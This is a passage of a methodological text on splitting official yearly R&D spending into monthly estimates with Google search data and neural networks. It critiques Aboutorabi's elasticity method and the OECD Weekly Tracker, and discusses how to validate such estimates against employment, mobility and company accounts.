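With only 18 yearly totals, a regression can use only a few of the 57 search topics. Aboutorabi also argues that regression methods may miss features of the data, and proposes using the trained network and all the topics instead. The researcher measures how strongly the network's estimate reacts to each topic, then uses those reactions as weights to divide the official total among the months.

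### Measuring the elasticities

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in a model's output for a 1% change in one input. Aboutorabi calculates elasticities from the AGT network, whose search inputs are each topic's average index in the three previous years. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one row of the training data and record the network's estimate.
2. Raise one topic's average index by about 1%. The exact amount is random and follows a normal distribution centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.
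3. Record the new estimate and divide its percentage change by the percentage change in the index.
4. Repeat this with other draws and rows, and average the results into one elasticity for each topic and country.

If a 1% increase in an index, from 50 to 50.5, raises the estimate by 0.2%, from $700 billion to $701.4 billion, the elasticity is 0.2.

The random draws make little difference because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the ratio is nearly always the same for such small changes. About one draw in 44 is negative and lowers the index, which is harmless for the same reason. But the elasticity can't be calculated for a topic that scored 0 all year, because 1% of its score is also 0.

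Each topic enters the network three times, once for each past year, and the paper's formula doesn't show how to combine the three elasticities into one. If the network's output depends on growth in searches, for example, the elasticity might be 0.5 for last year's index and −0.5 for the year before. Adding or averaging the two would give zero, so the topic would get no weight even though it affects the output.

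Each elasticity is also based on little data. The average covers at most 15 different years for the United States and six for Switzerland. Networks that start from different random weights could estimate the yearly totals equally well and still have very different elasticities. A researcher can check this by calculating a separate monthly series from each of the ten networks. If the ten series are high in different months, their average is not reliable either.

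### From elasticities to months

Let $Y$ be the official total for a year, $s_{k,m}$ the index of topic $k$ in month $m$, and $\eta_k$ the topic's elasticity. The topic's share for the month and the estimate of that month's spending are

$$p_{k,m}=\frac{s_{k,m}}{\sum_{l=1}^{12}s_{k,l}},\qquad \hat y_m=Y\,\frac{\sum_k\eta_k\,p_{k,m}}{\sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_k\eta_k\,p_{k,l}}.$$

The formula is simpler than it looks. Each topic's shares add up to 1 over the year, so the denominator is just the sum of the elasticities, and

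$$\hat y_m=Y\sum_k w_k\,p_{k,m},\qquad w_k=\frac{\eta_k}{\sum_j\eta_j}.$$

Each month therefore receives a weighted average of the topics' shares for that month. The network contributes only the 57 weights for each country, which stay the same in every year. The averaging removes any threshold effects or interactions between topics that the network learned. The division itself is linear, which weakens the argument for using a neural network.

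Researchers can easily check how much the network contributes by repeating the division with equal weights for all topics. If the monthly series barely changes, the network's yearly accuracy is unrelated to the quality of the monthly estimates.

The next table divides a total of 120 over four quarters using two topics. The last three columns show the results for different pairs of elasticities, with topic A's elasticity listed first.

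| Quarter | Share of topic A | Share of topic B | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.3 and −0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 34.5 | 48 | 210 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 21 | −6 | −330 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 34.5 | 48 | 210 |

In the first case the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the third quarter gets $0.75\times0.15+0.25\times0.25=0.175$ of the total, or 21. In the second case the elasticities add up to only 0.1, so the weights are 3 and −2, and the third quarter gets −6, which is impossible because spending can't be negative. In the third case the elasticities almost cancel out, and the results are absurd. All three columns add up to 120.

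If the elasticities have a negative sum, every weight has the opposite sign to its elasticity. With elasticities of 0.1 for topic A and −0.3 for topic B, the third quarter gets 36, the most of any quarter. Yet topic A, the only topic that varies, has a positive elasticity and is at its lowest in that quarter.

Aboutorabi does not describe a rule preventing negative elasticities or negative months, though the published code may contain one. Negative elasticities are quite likely because the share of Google searches that are about science has fallen since 2004 while research spending has grown. A network could easily learn to associate a smaller share with higher spending.

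Regression methods can also produce negative months, and the Python package by Vera-Jaramillo corrects them by finding the non-negative series that is closest to the original and still adds up to the official total. For the second case in the table, it subtracts 2 from each positive quarter and sets the third to zero, which gives 46, 28, 0 and 46. These figures add up correctly but are a poor estimate, because no country stops all research for three months. It is better to treat a negative month as a sign that the weights are wrong.

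### How far the months should move

A less visible flaw of the rescaling step is that only the ratios between the elasticities affect the result. Elasticities of 0.03 and 0.01 give exactly the same estimates as 0.3 and 0.1, so a network that hardly reacts to searches produces monthly estimates that vary as much as those from a network that reacts strongly.

Taken literally, the elasticities imply much smaller movements. In the third quarter, topic A's searches are 40% below their average for the year. With an elasticity of 0.3, spending should be 12% below its average of 30, which is 26.4. The method gives 21, or 30% below. In monthly form, the literal version is

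$$\hat y_m=\frac{Y}{12}\Big[1+\sum_k\eta_k\,(12\,p_{k,m}-1)\Big].$$

These estimates add up to the official total without rescaling, because each topic's deviations from its yearly average cancel out. In all three cases in the table, this version gives 31.8, 30, 26.4 and 31.8. Aboutorabi's formula is the same except that it divides the sum by the total of the elasticities, which multiplies every movement by 2.5 in the first case, 10 in the second and 100 in the third.

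The literal version can still produce negative months if some elasticities are large. But if all the elasticities are close to zero, it splits the yearly total evenly across the months, which is sensible when searches carry no information.

### Past years, seasons and the new year

The elasticities describe searches in earlier years, but the method applies them to the current year's months. Suppose the network learns that 1% more searches about patents in 2022, 2023 and 2024 go with 0.2% more research spending in 2025. The method then estimates higher spending for the months of 2025 when people searched most for patents. This is valid only if the relation also holds for searches in the same year and for single months, and the network was trained on neither.

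If searches really come a year before spending, the search pattern of 2024 would be a better guide to monthly spending in 2025. A network trained on the current year's average index would at least use searches and spending from the same year. This is possible because the official total is known and the year's searches are complete by the time the researcher divides the total.

The method also carries seasonal changes in searching over into its spending estimates. Suppose all the topics score 50 in most months but 35 in July and August, when students are on holiday. Dividing the American total of $937.2 billion for 2023 then gives $57.5 billion for each summer month and $82.2 billion for every other month. Research spending includes salaries, which laboratories keep paying in August, so a 30% drop is not credible. As with Chow–Lin, seasonally adjusting the topics beforehand would remove this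 false drop.

News events can cause the same kind of error. If a topic scores 10 in eleven months and 100 in the remaining month, that month accounts for 48% of the topic's yearly searches. If the topic has a weight of 0.2 and all the other topics are flat, the month gets 16% of the year's spending, more than twice as much as any other month.

Shared seasonal patterns may also explain why two of the study's methods agree. Aboutorabi reports a correlation of 0.66 between the growth rates of the network's monthly estimates for the United States and those from the sparse regression method. The correlation between the sparse method and Chow–Lin is only 0.25. The network and the sparse method both start from the full set of topics, whereas Chow–Lin used six inputs, so a shared summer dip could produce much of their agreement even if neither series is right.

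The method divides each year separately and does not smooth the change from December to January, so it has the January jump described for proportional division. Steady growth in searches makes the jump worse. Suppose an index rises evenly over eight quarters, from 40 to 75, and spending is 120 in each year. The estimates are 25.3, 28.4, 31.6 and 34.7 for the first year's quarters, and 26.7, 28.9, 31.1 and 33.3 for the second year's. Estimated spending falls by 23% at the new year, although searches rose and the official total did not change.

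One remedy is to use the network's weights to build an indicator for Denton's method or Chow–Lin. The researcher divides each topic by its average over all the years, then uses the weights to combine the topics into one monthly index. Either method links the years together. Chow–Lin would also estimate from the yearly totals how strongly spending follows the index, which is information the rescaling step discards. With a single indicator, it has only two coefficients to fit. The weights must be mostly positive, because large negative weights can make the index fall below zero. Vera-Jaramillo's package warns users when the indicator in Denton's proportional method changes sign.

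### Cutting the year short

In an appendix, Aboutorabi describes another way to get monthly figures from a network. This network uses each topic's yearly search totals, including the current year's. After training, the researcher runs it with the full year's searches, then with January to November only, then January to October, and so on. Subtracting each estimate from the one before it gives the estimated spending for one month, starting with December and working backward.

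Suppose the network estimates yearly spending as 60 plus 0.1 times the sum of the monthly index values, and the index is 50 every month. The estimate is 120 for the full year and 115 without December, so December gets 5. Each of the other months also gets 5, for a total of 60. The remaining 60 comes from the constant, and the appendix does not explain how to distribute it among the months.

A curved relation wrongly makes a month's estimated spending depend on its place in the year. If the estimate is proportional to the square root of the searches so far that year, and the index is again the same every month, January gets $120\sqrt{1/12}=34.6$ and December gets $120\,(1-\sqrt{11/12})=5.1$.

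Aboutorabi says in a footnote that this method does not perform as well as the elasticity method, but gives no figures or reasons. Without official monthly data, it is unclear how performance could be judged. The most likely reason for poor results is that the network had no training examples resembling the shortened years. If a topic's yearly sum is usually about 600, with a standard deviation of 40, a year that contains only January's 50 is almost 14 standard deviations below the average.

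Training the network on incomplete years, as with the MGT input set, would not fix the method, even though the inputs would then resemble the training data. Every row for a year has the same target, the full yearly total. If the network estimates 700 from searches up to May and 705 from searches up to June, the difference of 5 is a revision to its estimate for the year and does not measure how much laboratories spent in June.

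Another option is to give the network twelve-month averages that end in different months, which do resemble its training data. The difference between its estimates for the years ending in June 2023 and May 2023 would then be the change in spending from June 2022 to June 2023. If American spending grows by 5% a year, that change is only about $4 billion, while a 1% error in one of the yearly estimates is more than $9 billion. The method would work only if the errors in neighbouring estimates were almost identical.

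### Feeding weekly searches to a quarterly model

The OECD Weekly Tracker estimates how much GDP in a given week differed from GDP in the same week of the previous year, without dividing totals. Woloszko trains a neural network on quarterly averages of searches and quarterly GDP growth, then gives the same network weekly searches.

This works only if the frequency-neutral assumption holds from quarters to weeks. Woloszko states this assumption and notes that nobody can check the weekly figures directly because no official weekly GDP exists. The elasticity method makes the same assumption but extends it further, from years to months. It also uses index levels instead of growth rates, so long-term changes in Google's user base can affect which month gets the most money.

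The assumption can fail when searches and spending happen at different times. For example, if people search for flights two months before they travel, quarterly searches and quarterly travel spending will still be related, because some of the searches and trips fall in the same quarter. But a weekly model will put the spending two months too early.

The assumption can be partly tested because the United Kingdom and Canada publish monthly GDP. Woloszko uses these figures to train the network, alongside quarterly figures for the other countries. Training instead on quarterly data alone and then estimating British and Canadian monthly growth would show how well the relation carries over from quarters to months, though not to weeks.

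The tracker's weekly estimates for early 2020 show American growth falling from +2.4% in the first week of March to −10.2% in the last, and British growth falling from +0.4% to −20% over the same month and reaching −24% in mid-April. Woloszko describes the drops as broadly consistent with official GDP for the second quarter. But this is weak evidence, because the network behind the weekly series was trained on all the GDP figures published by the time of writing, including those for that quarter. In simulated forecasts made without that quarter's figures, the tracker captured only about 60% of the fall on average.

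The published confidence bands do not cover uncertainty about the frequency-neutral assumption either. Woloszko retrained the model on 1,300 random resamples of the data and measured how much the estimates varied. All of those models make the assumption, so the bands would be just as narrow if it were false.

### Why the weeks need not match the quarter

Even if the network's quarterly estimates are exactly right, its weekly estimates may not average to them. This happens whenever the relation is curved, as Woloszko found for searches about unemployment benefits.

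Suppose that $s$ is the percentage rise in these searches over a year earlier, and growth is 2% as long as $s$ is 20 or less. Above that, each additional point lowers growth by 0.1 points:

$$f(s)=2-0.1\max(0,\,s-20).$$

Suppose a crisis begins near the end of a quarter, so that $s$ is 0 for eleven weeks and 130 for the last two. The quarterly average is 20, so the quarterly estimate is 2%. The weekly estimates are 2% for eleven weeks and −9% for two, and they average 0.3%. With the straight line $4-0.1s$, the quarterly estimate would also be 2%, and the weekly estimates, 4% for eleven weeks and −9% for two, would average exactly 2%.

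For a smooth curve, the size of the gap is roughly

$$\overline{f(s)}-f(\bar s)\approx\tfrac12 f''(\bar s)\,\mathrm{Var}(s),$$

where the bars denote averages over the quarter, $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, and $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of searches within the quarter. The gap is small when searches are stable and large when they change quickly. Weekly estimates are therefore least consistent with quarterly ones in a crisis, which is also when governments most want them.

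Noise in the index has the same effect. If the true value of $s$ is 20 every week, but sampling error makes it 10 in half the weeks and 30 in the other half, the weekly estimates are 2% and 1%. Their average is 1.5%, half a point too low.

The elasticity method avoids this particular problem because its division is linear, at the cost of discarding the curves that the network has learned.

### Making the months agree with the total

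Jung shows that even a linear model can fail when applied to a shorter period than it was trained on. Jung trains a model of quarterly GDP growth on the summed monthly growth rates of indicators such as industrial production, then gives it one month at a time. Suppose the model estimates quarterly GDP growth as 0.3% plus 0.5 times the indicator's growth over the quarter. If the indicator grows by 0.2% each month, its quarterly growth is 0.6%, and the model's estimate for GDP is also 0.6%. Given a single month, the model estimates 0.4%, and three such months add up to 1.2%, twice the quarterly estimate, because the 0.3% constant is counted three times.

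Jung therefore calls the raw output a signal that is "not directly interpretable as a monthly growth rate," and changes it as little as possible to make it agree with official quarterly growth. The link between the two is

$$Y_q=\tfrac13y_m+\tfrac23y_{m-1}+y_{m-2}+\tfrac23y_{m-3}+\tfrac13y_{m-4},$$

where $m$ is the last month of the quarter. Five months appear because quarterly growth compares the average of three months with the average of the previous three. If monthly growth is 0.2% throughout, the weights add up to 3 and quarterly growth is 0.6%.

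The ratio of official quarterly growth to the model's raw figure, 0.5 in the example, helps show whether the model's monthly estimates are reliable. If the ratio stays near 1, the model's monthly signal is already about the right size. If it varies a lot from one quarter to the next, the adjusted figures depend mostly on the adjustment, and the model may be wrong about individual months.

In the extreme case of British GDP, none of Jung's four models explained even 10% of the variation in quarterly growth, yet the monthly series had a correlation of 0.999 with the official monthly GDP level, and using a neural network instead of Chow–Lin made almost no difference. The quarterly totals fixed the level of the series every three months, so there was little room for error. A yearly total fixes it only once every twelve months, so a poor model can do much more damage.

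### Training on the months themselves

A network could also learn monthly spending directly. Its output $g(x_{t,m})$ would be the spending in month $m$ of year $t$, and training would minimise

$$\sum_t\Big(Y_t-\sum_{m=1}^{12}g(x_{t,m})\Big)^2.$$

This removes the averaging problem, because the network applies the same curve to months in training and in use. Jung suggests training on monthly data as a next step for GDP and expects it to increase the effective sample size. Monthly training would add search data but no official figures, so a model of research spending would still have only about a hundred yearly totals to learn from.

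Those totals also would not determine the seasonal pattern. If the network added $5 billion to every May and subtracted $5 billion from every October, each year's sum and the training error would not change. The month indicators in Aboutorabi's inputs would let the network do this, so the researcher would have to remove them and seasonally adjust the searches.

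## Checking monthly estimates against independent series

When there are no official monthly figures, the best check on a monthly split is an *independent series*, which was not used to build the estimate but should move with true spending. Aboutorabi compared the network's monthly figures for the United States with figures from two other methods and with employment in research firms. Woloszko compared the OECD Weekly Tracker with data on people's movements during the pandemic.

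### Agreement between methods

Aboutorabi reports these correlations between the three monthly series.

| Methods compared | Levels | Monthly growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Network and sparse method | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Network and Chow–Lin | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| Sparse method and Chow–Lin | 0.87 | 0.25 |

None of the three series is independent of the others. All of them divide the same yearly totals using Google search data, and Chow–Lin uses six inputs selected with the network. They also share sampling noise, because Aboutorabi downloaded each topic five times and used the same average in every method. If the patents index is too high in March by chance, every method that relies on it will assign too much spending to that month.

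The shared totals alone can produce a high correlation in levels. Let $B$ be the variance of the yearly averages and $W$ the variance of the months around them, the same for both series. If the movements within the year have a correlation of $\rho$ between the two series, the levels have a correlation of

$$r=\frac{B+\rho W}{B+W}.$$

If $B$ is nine times $W$ and the two monthly splits are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), then $r=9/10=0.9$. Even if one series falls whenever the other rises within the year ($\rho=-1$), the correlation between the levels is still 0.8.

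A ratio of nine to one is ordinary. The American totals for 2019 to 2023 average between $55.4 billion and $78.1 billion a month, depending on the year, with a standard deviation of $8.5 billion. The table shows the correlation in levels between two unrelated splits of these totals.

| Typical movement within the year | Correlation between unrelated splits |
|---|---|
| 2% of an average month | 0.98 |
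| 4% | 0.91 |
| 8% | 0.72 |

The study's 0.93 and 0.73 would therefore not be surprising even if the methods disagreed completely about the months.

Using growth rates removes most of this effect, but some can remain at the new year. The network's series jumps in January, and so does the sparse method's if its estimate of $\rho$, here the persistence of the monthly errors, is close to zero. Suppose two series both jump by 5% every January, while their other monthly changes are unrelated and typically 2%. Their growth rates then have a correlation of about 0.3, entirely because of the January jump.

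The growth rates also show a problem with treating the three series as separate measurements of the same thing. Suppose each series equalled true spending plus an independent error. The correlation between any two would then be the product of their correlations with true spending. The product of the three pairwise correlations would be a square, which cannot be negative, but $0.66\times(-0.17)\times0.25$ is about −0.03.

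Aboutorabi treats the −0.17 as no different from zero, although its p-value is 0.02. But even a value of zero would mean that either the network's series or Chow–Lin's is unrelated to true growth. That series should then be unrelated to the sparse method's too, so either the methods share errors or the 0.25 is an accident. Shared errors are more likely, because the methods share inputs.

### Employment in research services

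Aboutorabi's other comparison uses American employment in scientific research and development services, an industry of firms and laboratories whose main activity is research. The study correlates monthly growth in employment with monthly growth in estimated spending at various lags. A lag of 5 compares employment growth in June with spending growth the previous January, and a lag of −5 compares it with spending growth the following November.

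The study lists only coefficients with a p-value below 0.01. There are fifteen.

| Method | Positive coefficients | Negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.27 at −2, 0.21 at 4, 0.29 at 5 | −0.39 at −5, −0.20 at −4, −0.42 at one other lag |
| Sparse method | 0.22 at 4 | −0.32 and −0.25 at −5 and −4 |
| Chow–Lin | 0.46 at 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.20 at 5 | −0.37 at −2, −0.22 at −3, −0.25 at 3 |

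Seven of the coefficients are positive and eight are negative. At a lag of −2, the network's series rises after hiring rises, while the Chow–Lin series falls. The study's abstract nevertheless describes the result as "a strong correlation with monthly R&D employment data". The network's largest coefficient in absolute value, −0.42, accounts for about 18% of the variation in growth and means that higher employment growth goes with lower spending growth.

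### A test that every result passes

Before giving the results, Aboutorabi explains that hiring and research spending could be related in almost any way. Spending could rise after hiring, because new employees may need equipment, or before it, because a laboratory may buy an expensive machine before it hires people to run it. If laboratories replace people with machines, the relation could be negative or absent. Aboutorabi then concludes from the significant correlations that all three methods capture meaningful aspects of research spending.

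The warning is reasonable, but it leaves the conclusion unsupported. A result is evidence for a monthly split only if a good split would produce it more often than a bad one. Suppose a researcher thinks a split has a 20% chance of following true spending, and predicts a positive correlation at a lag of 0. If good splits pass this test 80% of the time and bad ones 10%, a pass raises the chance from 20% to 67%. If every result counts as a pass, whether a correlation of either sign at any lag or no correlation, good and bad splits pass equally often and the chance stays at 20%.

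Salaries make up most of the cost of research. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper on how the agency counts research as investment, puts wages and salaries at 58% of costs in research services in 2007 and 61% in 2012. If headcount rises by 1% and pay stays the same, spending rises by about 0.6% in the same month, unless other costs fall. They would have to fall by about 1.5% to cancel out the increase. The simplest prediction is therefore a positive correlation between headcount and spending at a lag of 0.

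Only Chow–Lin's series has one, at 0.46. The network's positive coefficients are at −2, 4 and 5, and the sparse method's is at 4. This is some evidence against the network's split, but it would be stronger if someone had made the prediction before seeing the table.

### Thirty-three correlations

The significant lags run from −5 to 5. If Aboutorabi tested all eleven lags for each of the three methods, the study ran 33 tests. With a 1% threshold, unrelated series would produce about one false positive in every three such studies, so repeated testing alone cannot explain the fifteen significant results.

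But the 1% threshold assumes that each month's growth is unrelated to growth in other months. The p-values correspond to about 160 months of data, at which point a correlation of 0.20 just passes. If growth in one month has a correlation of $\phi_1$ with growth in the next month in one series and $\phi_2$ in the other, and these links fade steadily over time, the standard error of the correlation between the two series is roughly

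$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_1\phi_2}{1-\phi_1\phi_2}}.$$

With $n=160$ and a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5 in both series, the significance threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and eight of the fifteen coefficients pass. With autocorrelations of 0.8, it rises to 0.43 and only Chow–Lin's 0.46 passes. Monthly growth in research employment may be less persistent than 0.8 implies, but the Chow–Lin series can be very smooth because the method often spreads unexplained spending gradually over the months.

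Seasons are a bigger problem because their effect does not disappear with more years of data. Suppose research firms hire every June, and spending estimates rise every September because students return and search for research topics. The growth rates will then be positively correlated when the lag lines up June with September and negatively correlated at some other lags, even if neither series affects the other. Aboutorabi describes no seasonal adjustment of either series. The method also creates a seasonal pattern, the network's January jump.

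The next table gives a rough estimate of how many of the 33 tests would pass the 1% threshold if the two series had fixed but unrelated seasonal patterns.

| Share of each series' variation that is seasonal | Expected false results out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 15 |

The signs of the study's correlations also look seasonal. If both series follow a smooth wave with two peaks a year, correlations at lags six months apart should have the same sign, and those at lags three or nine months apart should have opposite signs. Nine pairs of coefficients in the results table have lags that allow this check, and all nine fit the pattern. For example, the Chow–Lin coefficients are −0.22 at a lag of −3 months, 0.46 at 0 and −0.25 at 3. Searches about research could produce such a wave if they dip in summer and at Christmas.

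Random signs would fit the pattern this well only about one time in a hundred. This figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was chosen after looking at the numbers and others could have been found. Seasonally adjusting both series and repeating the correlations would settle the question.

### How much research the employment series covers

According to BEA, companies classified in the research services industry spent $12.0 billion on research in 2007, excluding work paid for by the federal government. That was about 3% of the total American research spending in BEA's accounts, which was $360 billion.

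That figure is too low for the employment series if the series classifies each workplace separately, as payroll surveys usually do. A drug maker's free-standing laboratory then counts as research services, even though the company counts as manufacturing. BEA estimates that research in company headquarters and separate research establishments of this kind cost $64.6 billion. Nonprofit institutions performed another $23.8 billion of research, which BEA estimates mainly from data on tax-exempt research establishments. Adding both brings the total to about $100 billion, or 28%. The true share is probably somewhat lower because headquarters count as another industry, though federally funded work at private research firms would raise it.

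This employment series excludes universities, which performed 15% of national research, and the federal government's own laboratories, which performed 8%. It also excludes research in factories and software companies. Even a perfect monthly estimate of national research spending could therefore correlate only weakly with the series.

Suppose research spending divides equally among five sectors whose monthly growth rates are unrelated. Each sector's growth then has a correlation of 0.45 with growth in the total. If employment growth in one sector has a correlation of 0.6 with that sector's spending growth, its correlation with growth in total spending is about 0.27. If growth in the monthly estimates of total spending has a correlation of only 0.5 with true growth, the correlation between employment growth and estimated growth falls to 0.13. A researcher would need almost forty years of monthly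 data to have a good chance of detecting such a weak relation.

Real sectors share some movements, so the true figure might be higher. But coefficients of 0.46 and −0.42 are stronger than one would expect from a partial indicator and an uncertain split. Shared seasonal patterns would explain their size more easily.

### Mobility and the weekly tracker

Woloszko had no official weekly GDP figures to check the tracker against, so compared its weekly estimates with an index built from Google's mobility reports, which used the locations of Google Maps users to measure how much people moved around. The index averages visits to workplaces and leisure destinations.

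The comparison covers 2020 in France, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and the United Kingdom. In four of these countries the tracker and the mobility index fell at the same time in March, and in Japan the tracker fell first. The two series rebounded at similar times and by similar relative amounts between May and July. Woloszko shows the comparison in graphs and gives no correlation.

The mobility comparison is better evidence than the employment comparison. Mobility data come from phone locations rather than searches, and they change from day to day, so they can reveal timing errors that quarterly GDP cannot. Woloszko also had a clear expectation about the sign and timing of the relationship, because lockdowns kept people at home and stopped much economic activity in the same weeks. If the tracker had put the collapse in February or May, the graphs would have shown the mismatch.

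The 2020 lockdowns are an easy test of a tracker's timing because they abruptly changed almost any series about daily life, including many only weakly related to GDP. Office workers who began working from home, for example, stopped commuting, which lowered measured mobility, but they still produced much of their usual output. A tracker that responded only to lockdowns would have passed this test but would miss a recession that had no lockdown.

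The tracker's training data included monthly GDP for the United Kingdom and Canada, so France, New Zealand and Japan are more informative cases.

The comparison cannot cover normal times, because the mobility data span only 32 months, all during or just after the pandemic. They start in mid-February 2020, and Google stopped updating the reports in mid-October 2022, according to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting that uses mobility data for electricity demand.

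The year 2020 would be a harder test for research spending. American spending rose 7.7% that year, before adjusting for inflation, even though searches changed sharply in the spring. If a monthly split shows research collapsing in April 2020 and catching up later, the researcher should suspect that it reflects the lockdown's effect on searches rather than on spending. Company accounts can help check this.

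### Quarterly company accounts

The OECD's Short-term Financial Tracker of Business R&D (SwiFTBeRD), a dashboard of company accounts, comes closest to a direct record of research spending within the year. In June 2026 it covered 60 companies, which account for about 46% of research spending by the 2,000 companies worldwide that spend the most on it. Those 2,000 account for over 90% of business research, so the 60 companies account for roughly two fifths of all business research worldwide.

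The OECD adjusts the accounts to bring them closer to the official definition. For example, it adds research costs that companies recorded as assets and removes the value of research they acquired by taking over other firms. It updates the figures each quarter, using data about one quarter old.

The OECD compared the panel's yearly growth with official growth in business research across its member countries. The two followed a similar pattern but differed by up to one or two percentage points in some years. The main gap, in 2023, arose because high inflation in Türkiye distorted the price index the OECD used to adjust the panel's figures. The panel also predicted official growth better than GDP or investment did. In 2020, GDP fell across the OECD area but business research did not. The series starts in 2018, so this evidence rests on only about six yearly growth rates.

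Someone estimating American research spending by month could add the 2020 estimates into quarters and compare them with the quarterly accounts. In those accounts, spending by automotive and aerospace companies fell sharply in the first quarter. Life-science companies also cut back at first but recovered in the third quarter as they developed vaccines and treatments, and spending by IT companies held up throughout. Monthly estimates that show a general slump would therefore not match the accounts.

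However, the panel is not a benchmark for any one country, because the OECD has no reliable way to assign companies' worldwide spending to countries and so publishes no national estimates from the dashboard. Users can apply their own weights to the industries' growth rates to show how a country with a given mix of industries might have fared, but the OECD describes the results as purely illustrative. Software and hardware companies account for over 60% of the panel's spending, so a boom at a few of them can hide cuts elsewhere. The accounts also do not cover universities or government laboratories.

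### Are the quarterly research figures real measurements?

The United States also publishes quarterly figures for research and development investment. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, includes them, adjusted for seasons and inflation, in *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*. They are a limited check on monthly estimates because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces them, has complete survey data only once a year and interpolates the quarters.

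| Period | How BEA divides yearly business research over quarters |
|---|---|
| 1947–1990 | No quarterly pattern |
| 1991–2007 | Wage data, with a 60% weight on research services |
| From 2008 | Research expenses in listed companies' quarterly accounts |

BEA assumes no quarterly pattern for universities, nonprofits or any level of government, so the quarterly series cannot confirm a search-based estimate for those sectors. They performed about a third of American research in 2012.

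BEA used wages in the same industry whose employment Aboutorabi used, so a split that matched both series from 2004 to 2007 would not have passed two separate tests. BEA did assume, though, that business research rises in roughly the same quarters as wages in research services, which supports predicting that pattern.

Since 2008, BEA's quarterly figures for business research have depended on company accounts, so checking monthly estimates against them largely means checking against those accounts. The check is worth doing, especially since BEA's figures cover American research investment while the OECD's panel covers the whole world. The researcher should use the figures not adjusted for inflation, because BEA also uses wage data to spread its research price index over the quarters.

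Estimates for the newest quarters can be even weaker evidence. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the national accounts handbook, BEA estimates recent research investment from company reports and a quarterly survey of service firms when these are available. When they are not, as in the first estimate for a quarter, its statisticians extend the trend by judgement. For universities in the current quarter, they use employment in education and health, most of which is unrelated to research.

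The yearly totals overlap too, because BEA takes its yearly research figures largely from the same surveys as the official totals. This inflates the correlation, so a researcher should subtract each year's average from both series before comparing them. Only 42 of the 56 quarters from 2008 to 2021 are then free to vary, since the fourth quarter of each year follows from the other three. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level.

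### Designing a stronger test

A better employment test would start with a written prediction, such as a positive correlation at a lag of 0, and treat results at any other lag as exploratory. The researcher would publish the coefficients for every lag tried, including the insignificant ones. If the theory allows any sign at any lag, employment is unsuitable for the test.

Both series also need seasonal adjustment. Year-on-year growth removes a fixed seasonal pattern, but neighbouring values share eleven of their twelve monthly changes. If monthly growth is otherwise unrelated over time, 160 such values contain about as much information as 20 independent ones, so a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 1% level. Estimating the seasonal pattern and subtracting it loses much less information.

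Shuffling the years is a simple way to detect remaining seasonal effects. The researcher matches the monthly spending estimates for 2012 with employment in 2016, those for 2013 with employment in 2009, and so on, then recalculates the correlation. January still lines up with January, so the shuffle preserves a correlation caused by the seasons but removes one caused by events in particular years. If the original coefficient is 0.46 and a thousand shuffles average 0.44, the research firms' actual hiring decisions have added almost nothing to the correlation.

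Placebos can replace either the searches or the employment series. The researcher can use unrelated searches to split the same yearly totals into months, as with the placebo topics for yearly estimates, and count how often the results track research employment as closely as the original estimates do. The researcher can also keep the research searches and compare the estimates with employment in restaurants or hairdressing. If estimated research spending follows hairdressers' employment as closely as it follows research employment, the estimates probably reflect a general seasonal or business-cycle pattern.

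Every comparison should include a monthly split made without search data. Denton's method with a flat indicator produces one from the official yearly totals alone. Its growth rates may correlate somewhat with employment simply because research grew faster in some years than in others, and a search-based split has to correlate more strongly than that.

The table lists what a researcher could learn from a good result in each check.

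| Check | What a good result establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Methods agree in levels | They divided the same yearly totals | Any agreement about the months |
| Methods agree in growth rates | They respond alike to the searches | That searches follow spending within the year |
| Employment correlation at any lag, with either sign | The two series share some pattern, possibly seasonal | That the monthly split is right |
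| Employment correlation at a lag and sign fixed in advance, after seasonal adjustment | The split follows hiring in research services | Timing in universities, government and most company laboratories |
| Weekly tracker matches mobility in 2020 | The tracker dated a sudden collapse correctly | Accuracy in ordinary weeks, or the size of changes in GDP |
| Quarterly totals match company accounts | Timing of large companies' research between quarters | Timing within a quarter, or public research |
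| Quarterly totals match BEA's research investment | From 2008, much the same as company accounts, for the United States | Timing in sectors that BEA divides without a quarterly pattern |
| Research searches beat placebo searches | Their subject adds information | That the information is accurate enough to use |
| The method recovers a known series whose months were hidden | It can work when the indicator is good | That research searches are a good indicator |

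## Keeping the estimate reliable in use

A model that passes every test on past data can still become inaccurate later, because people change what they search for and Google changes its search engine. The best-documented case is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure. Google closed it in 2015, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google Trends* (2026).

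### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

The original model was a regression with one input, the average of the 45 searches that had matched the official figures most closely between September 2003 and March 2007. Choosing the closest matches made a good fit to those years almost certain. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was a harder test. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, found that the model's estimates for the spring wave had a correlation of only 0.29 with the official figures. For the autumn wave the correlation was 0.92, but the model estimated a peak of 4.3% of doctor visits, compared with the 7.7% reported by the CDC.

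Google then rebuilt the model with about 160 searches and removed those about flu complications or general interest in flu. For almost three years the typical error was 0.3 percentage points. In the winter of 2012–13 that error rose to 2.2 points, and the model estimated a peak of 10.6% when the official figure was 6.1%. The correlation that season was still 0.93 because the estimates rose and fell at about the right times, so anyone monitoring only the correlation would have missed the problem.

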